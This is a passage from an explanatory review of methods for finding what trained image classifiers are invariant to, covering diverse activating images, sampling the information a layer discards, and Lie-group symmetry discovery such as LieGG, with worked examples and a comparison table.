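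The average distance between patches would be a poor substitute for the smallest distance, because it can miss identical patches. Six striped patches with evenly spaced phases are 108 degrees apart on average, but the average is the same when three of the patches have a phase of 0 degrees and the other three have a phase of 180. The smallest distance is 60 degrees in the first case and zero in the second.

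The number λ sets the trade-off between activation and variety. Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values, each double the last, and kept the largest one that left the average activation above 90% of the maximum. They first tested the method, with the threshold lowered to 80%, on an imperfect model of a complex cell, which responds slightly more to one phase than to the others. Without the last term, four of six searches found the same patch. With a suitable λ, the six patches covered the phases evenly.

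The VGG-19 experiments covered the 256 units of a layer in the third block. Compared with a search without the variety term, the smallest distance within a batch could grow by a factor of between 2 and about 100 while the units kept 90% of their activation. The larger factors are less impressive than they sound, because the search without that term can return near-duplicates. But units in a copy of the network with random weights were substantially less invariant on the same relative scale, so training is responsible for much of the effect.

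Some units responded to a texture wherever it fell, and a few of these were almost perfectly phase-invariant. To measure this, Cadena and colleagues optimised an image twice as wide as the patch the unit receives, so that every crop would excite the unit, and then divided the average activation for the crops by the average for the original batch. Other units responded to a shape only in a fixed position but tolerated small deformations of it. Units that scored high on one kind of tolerance tended to score low on the other.

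ResNet-50 had far fewer phase-invariant units in its early layers than VGG-19, and its batches were less varied on average. The two networks were trained on the same photographs and are about equally accurate, so neither the data nor the task forces a network to learn this invariance.

Cadena and colleagues' approach, which they call non-parametric, returns six separate images with no path between them. Tausani and colleagues' later method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, also returns separate images. In *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2023) instead learn a continuous family of images that all draw the same response from one unit, with separate directions for different kinds of change. They tested the method on model neurons with striped filters and on a network fitted to recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. In *Learning and Aligning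 Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) added a way to align the families of different neurons. These families have parameters, but we can infer little about what a whole layer ignores from what a single unit tolerates.

### Sampling what a layer discards

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, parameterize the information that a layer has lost. Let z be the layer's activations for an image x. They first train an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses x into a short code b and another (the decoder) reconstructs x from b. The code contains nearly everything in the image, including what the layer ignores.

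A second network, t, then computes v = t(b|z), a vector meant to hold only the information in b that z leaves out. This network is invertible, so v and z together determine b exactly. Training makes v follow a standard Gaussian distribution for every value of z.

Suppose the code is a single number, the image's brightness, and the layer's activations show only whether an image is dark or light. Dark images have an average brightness of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and light images average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both groups are Gaussian, the best t subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. A light image with brightness 0.9 then has v = 1. Keeping "light" and drawing v = −1 gives a light image with brightness 0.7. Combining v = 1 with "dark" gives a dark image with brightness 0.25.

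The loss for each training image is, up to a constant,

½‖v‖² − log |det ∇t|,

where the determinant measures how much t stretches or shrinks small regions of code space. The first term alone would reward a network that mapped every image to v = 0, but such a network shrinks everything to a point and makes the second term infinite. The classifier and the encoder stay fixed, and one autoencoder can serve for several layers or several classifiers, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

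Rombach and colleagues can combine what an ordinary classifier keeps from one image with what it ignores in another. Jacobsen and colleagues had to build an invertible classifier to do this. The diffusion model of Neukirch and colleagues also samples several images for one set of activations, but they did not design it to extract the ignored part of a given image.

Their clearest experiment has a known answer. They gave MNIST digits random colours and random coloured backgrounds, and trained SqueezeNet, a small classifier, to name the digit. Colour was useless for this task, so a good network should come to ignore it. To put names to the contents of the code, they trained another invertible network on pairs of images that shared a digit, a digit colour or a background colour. They then held v fixed, varied z and calculated how much of the variation in each factor this produced:

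| Training steps | Digit | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

Images sampled from the activations for a single 7 showed various digits at 4,000 steps, but nearly all showed a 7 at 36,000. The activations came from a late convolutional layer, so the network had discarded most of the colour before its final classification step, although it could have done so during that step. Kilcher and colleagues did not test their method on a case like this, where a wrong answer would have been obvious.

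Rombach and colleagues also applied the method to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 faces at several layers. The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in deeper layers, but glasses unexpectedly stayed in place throughout, so FaceNet apparently encodes glasses as part of a person's identity. To check this, the researchers edited single attributes of faces and ran the edited images through FaceNet. Its output was particularly sensitive to glasses and gender.

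That last step matters because a sample from v is only a prediction of what the layer ignores. Rombach and colleagues report that their samples from AlexNet's final output look far more natural than Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions, scoring 27.4 against 352.6 on a measure of distance from real photographs. But this measure doesn't involve AlexNet's response to the samples, and the realistic images from Teterwak and colleagues' GAN often failed a test of network response. Rombach and colleagues' samples also exclude unnatural images by design, and the 2017 grids tend to exclude them too.

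### One rule for every image

The same v can have different effects on different images. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (*Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018) looked instead for general transformations, such as rotations, by putting a small trainable module in front of a fixed AlexNet. The module turns two pairs of control numbers into two matrices, one that moves the image's points and one that changes its colours. If accuracy on a batch of images falls below a set level, training reduces the classification error. Otherwise, it makes the transformations larger.

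The module learned to rotate images by a few degrees, zoom out and shift colours slightly. These findings are modest, and a different training procedure might have found larger changes. But the training uses the unmodified network's accuracy, the main thing the 2017 generator lacks.

Moskalev and colleagues search for a general rule without training a module. Their method, LieGG, relies on the fact that a rotation by any angle consists of many tiny rotations in succession. A smooth family of transformations like these rotations is a Lie group, and its generator, a matrix h, describes the tiny step. The full transformation is exp(th) = I + th + (th)²/2 + …, where I is the identity matrix and t controls the size. If h has the rows 0 −1 and 1 0, exp(th) is a rotation by t radians.

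Let F be the network's output. As t increases from zero, an input x starts to move in the direction hx, and F stays constant at first if

Σ_i Σ_j (∂F/∂x_i) h_ij x_j = 0.

Backpropagation gives the derivatives, so each input gives one linear equation in the unknown entries of h. The set of all h that satisfy these equations, called their null space, contains the generators of the network's invariances.

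The length classifier and the coordinate classifier, which produced identical grids in the earlier two-pixel example, make a good test. The length classifier's output depends on F = x₁² + x₂², and after division by 2 the equation becomes

h₁₁x₁² + (h₁₂ + h₂₁)x₁x₂ + h₂₂x₂² = 0.

The image (1, 0) requires h₁₁ = 0, (0, 1) requires h₂₂ = 0, and (1, 1) then requires h₂₁ = −h₁₂, so the only solutions are multiples of the rotation generator. For the coordinate classifier, F = x₁ and the equation is h₁₁x₁ + h₁₂x₂ = 0. The same images require h₁₁ = h₁₂ = 0 and leave h₂₁ and h₂₂ free, so the invariant transformations change only the second pixel. LieGG distinguishes the two classifiers because it uses the output of the whole unmodified network.

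A matrix acting on all the pixel values of an MNIST image would have 784 × 784, or 614,656, unknown entries, so LieGG uses a 2 by 2 matrix that acts on positions instead. Each pixel's contribution to the equation is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel, times the slope of the image there, times the distance the point moves. LieGG first blurs the images slightly so that the slopes are meaningful. A 2 by 2 matrix always keeps the centre of the image in place, so this version cannot find invariance to shifts, which is the one invariance that a CNN's architecture is meant to provide.

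Trained networks satisfy the equations only approximately. LieGG collects the coefficients in a matrix ℰ, with one row per image, and uses singular value decomposition to find the h of length 1 that makes ‖ℰh‖ smallest. The "symmetry variance" is σ²/N, where σ is that smallest value and N is the number of images. For small t, the mean squared change in the output is about t²σ²/N. The method returns a best h even if the network has no invariance, so h indicates an approximate invariance only if σ is small.

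In the main MNIST experiment, two fully connected networks learned to classify rotated digits. LieGG recovered a rotation from both, though the one from the two-layer network also contained some stretching and slanting. The one from the six-layer network, which had four times as many weights, was closer to a pure rotation. Neither network was fully invariant. About 5% of the training images were enough for a precise estimate. As a positive control, a network with a built-in rotational symmetry had a symmetry variance of zero before training.

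Across networks of different sizes and depths, symmetry variance correlated with accuracy at −0.49. More invariant networks tended to be more accurate, but equally accurate networks could differ a good deal in invariance. Moskalev and colleagues also measured invariance in each layer of a seven-layer network. Changing the training procedure barely affected invariance in the last two layers but did affect it in the earlier ones.

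These experiments are weaker evidence that LieGG can discover invariances, because the digits had been rotated and rotation was the expected answer. All the trained networks were fully connected, so the results don't yet cover CNNs. The code printed with the paper takes the derivative of the sum of the network's outputs. If those outputs are the ten class scores, a transformation that raised the score for 1 and lowered the score for 7 by the same amount would appear to have no effect. Using a separate equation for each score would fix this.

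### Nonlinear rules

Thickening a stroke is not a linear change of position. The condition behind LieGG extends easily to more general changes, because it only requires the output to have zero slope in the direction of motion. Let α(x) be that direction, which may now be any smooth function of x. The condition is

Σ_i α_i(x) ∂F/∂x_i = 0,

and LieGG is the special case α(x) = hx. The left-hand side is an example of a Lie derivative. Otto and colleagues show that finding symmetries remains a null-space problem for nonlinear families of transformations, and that a similar formula covers equivariance. The experimenter still has to choose the family in which to search. The method also finds only transformations that can grow smoothly from no change at all, so it misses mirror images.

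For F = x₂ − x₁³, no 2 by 2 matrix other than zero satisfies the condition for every image. But α = (1, 3x₁²) does, since 1 × (−3x₁²) + 3x₁² × 1 = 0. It adds t to the first pixel and changes the second by the amount needed to keep F constant.

Hu, Li and Lin (2025), in *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data*, find such formulas by writing α as a weighted sum of terms from a library chosen in advance, such as 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. The unknown weights enter the equations linearly, so singular value decomposition again gives the solutions and shows how many there are. The example has twelve weights and only one solution, up to scale.

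A library with cubic terms would find more solutions, such as (x₁, 3x₁³) and (x₂, 3x₁²x₂), but these move images along the same curves as before and only change the speed. In *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields*, Shaw, Kunapuli and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to functions defined by neural networks. They point out that multiplying a solution by any function gives another solution, and they propose restricting the search to transformations that preserve distances, partly because more general searches can require a lot of computation.

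The restriction on α also makes a result meaningful. A digit classifier has 784 inputs and ten scores, so at any image there are at least 774 independent directions in which none of the scores changes to first order. Without the restriction, a search would find a vast number of invariances in any network, trained or not. A simple formula that works for thousands of images is informative because most simple formulas would fail.

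Hu and colleagues designed their method for data governed by differential equations. They tested it on physical systems and on identifying jets of particles from top quarks. Using the discovered symmetries for data augmentation made long simulations by neural networks more than 20% more accurate, which is the kind of reuse Kilcher and colleagues had hoped for. When applied to an image, though, the method moves each point and changes its brightness based only on that point's own position and brightness. It can therefore represent a slant but not a general thickening, because whether a background point should become part of the stroke depends on its neighbours.

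*LieDiscover* (2026) addresses another limit by adapting the library of terms instead of fixing it beforehand. It describes LieGG and LieSD, a 2025 method that also uses a trained network's derivatives to find symmetries, as mainly limited to linear transformations.

### Filters, images or rules

The methods differ in what their parameters control, and this largely determines what each can find.

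| Method | What the parameters describe | Role of the unmodified network | Scope | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilcher and colleagues | Alternative filters for one layer | None in the search for matches | One image at a time | Any that the search and penalty allow |
| Cadena and colleagues | None, only a batch of images | Gives the response of one unit | One unit | Any that the image model allows |
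| Rombach and colleagues | Information a layer discards | Gives the activations, but samples need a separate test | Any image, with effects that vary | Any that the decoder can draw |
| Bunne and colleagues | Matrices for position and colour | Its accuracy guides the training | One rule for all images | Affine changes |
| Moskalev and colleagues | Generator of a group | Its derivatives supply the equations | One rule for all images | Linear changes of position |
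| Hu and colleagues | Weights of the terms in a formula | Its derivatives supply the equations | One rule for all the data | Formulas built from the library |

A general rule such as LieGG's matrix is much easier to reuse than a grid, because it can transform a new image without another search. Neither the rule nor the grid is automatically safe for data augmentation. Jacobsen and colleagues found that a network can be invariant to changes that matter to the task, and training a second network on such changes would pass on the first one's mistakes.

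The rules that are easiest to reuse are also the least able to describe handwriting. One alternative is to look for a linear rule in an autoencoder's code instead of in the image. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2024 method called LaLiGAN does this for symmetries of data, but it gives no explicit formula for how the original inputs change. The same could be done for the 2017 digit classifier. Rombach and colleagues needed only 64 numbers to encode a coloured digit, so a generator acting on that code would have 4,096 unknown entries. The 60,000 training images would supply at least one equation each. If the decoder can draw thicker strokes, the search could find a rule for thickening them, and the derivatives of the unmodified classifier would measure how close it is to being invariant to the change.
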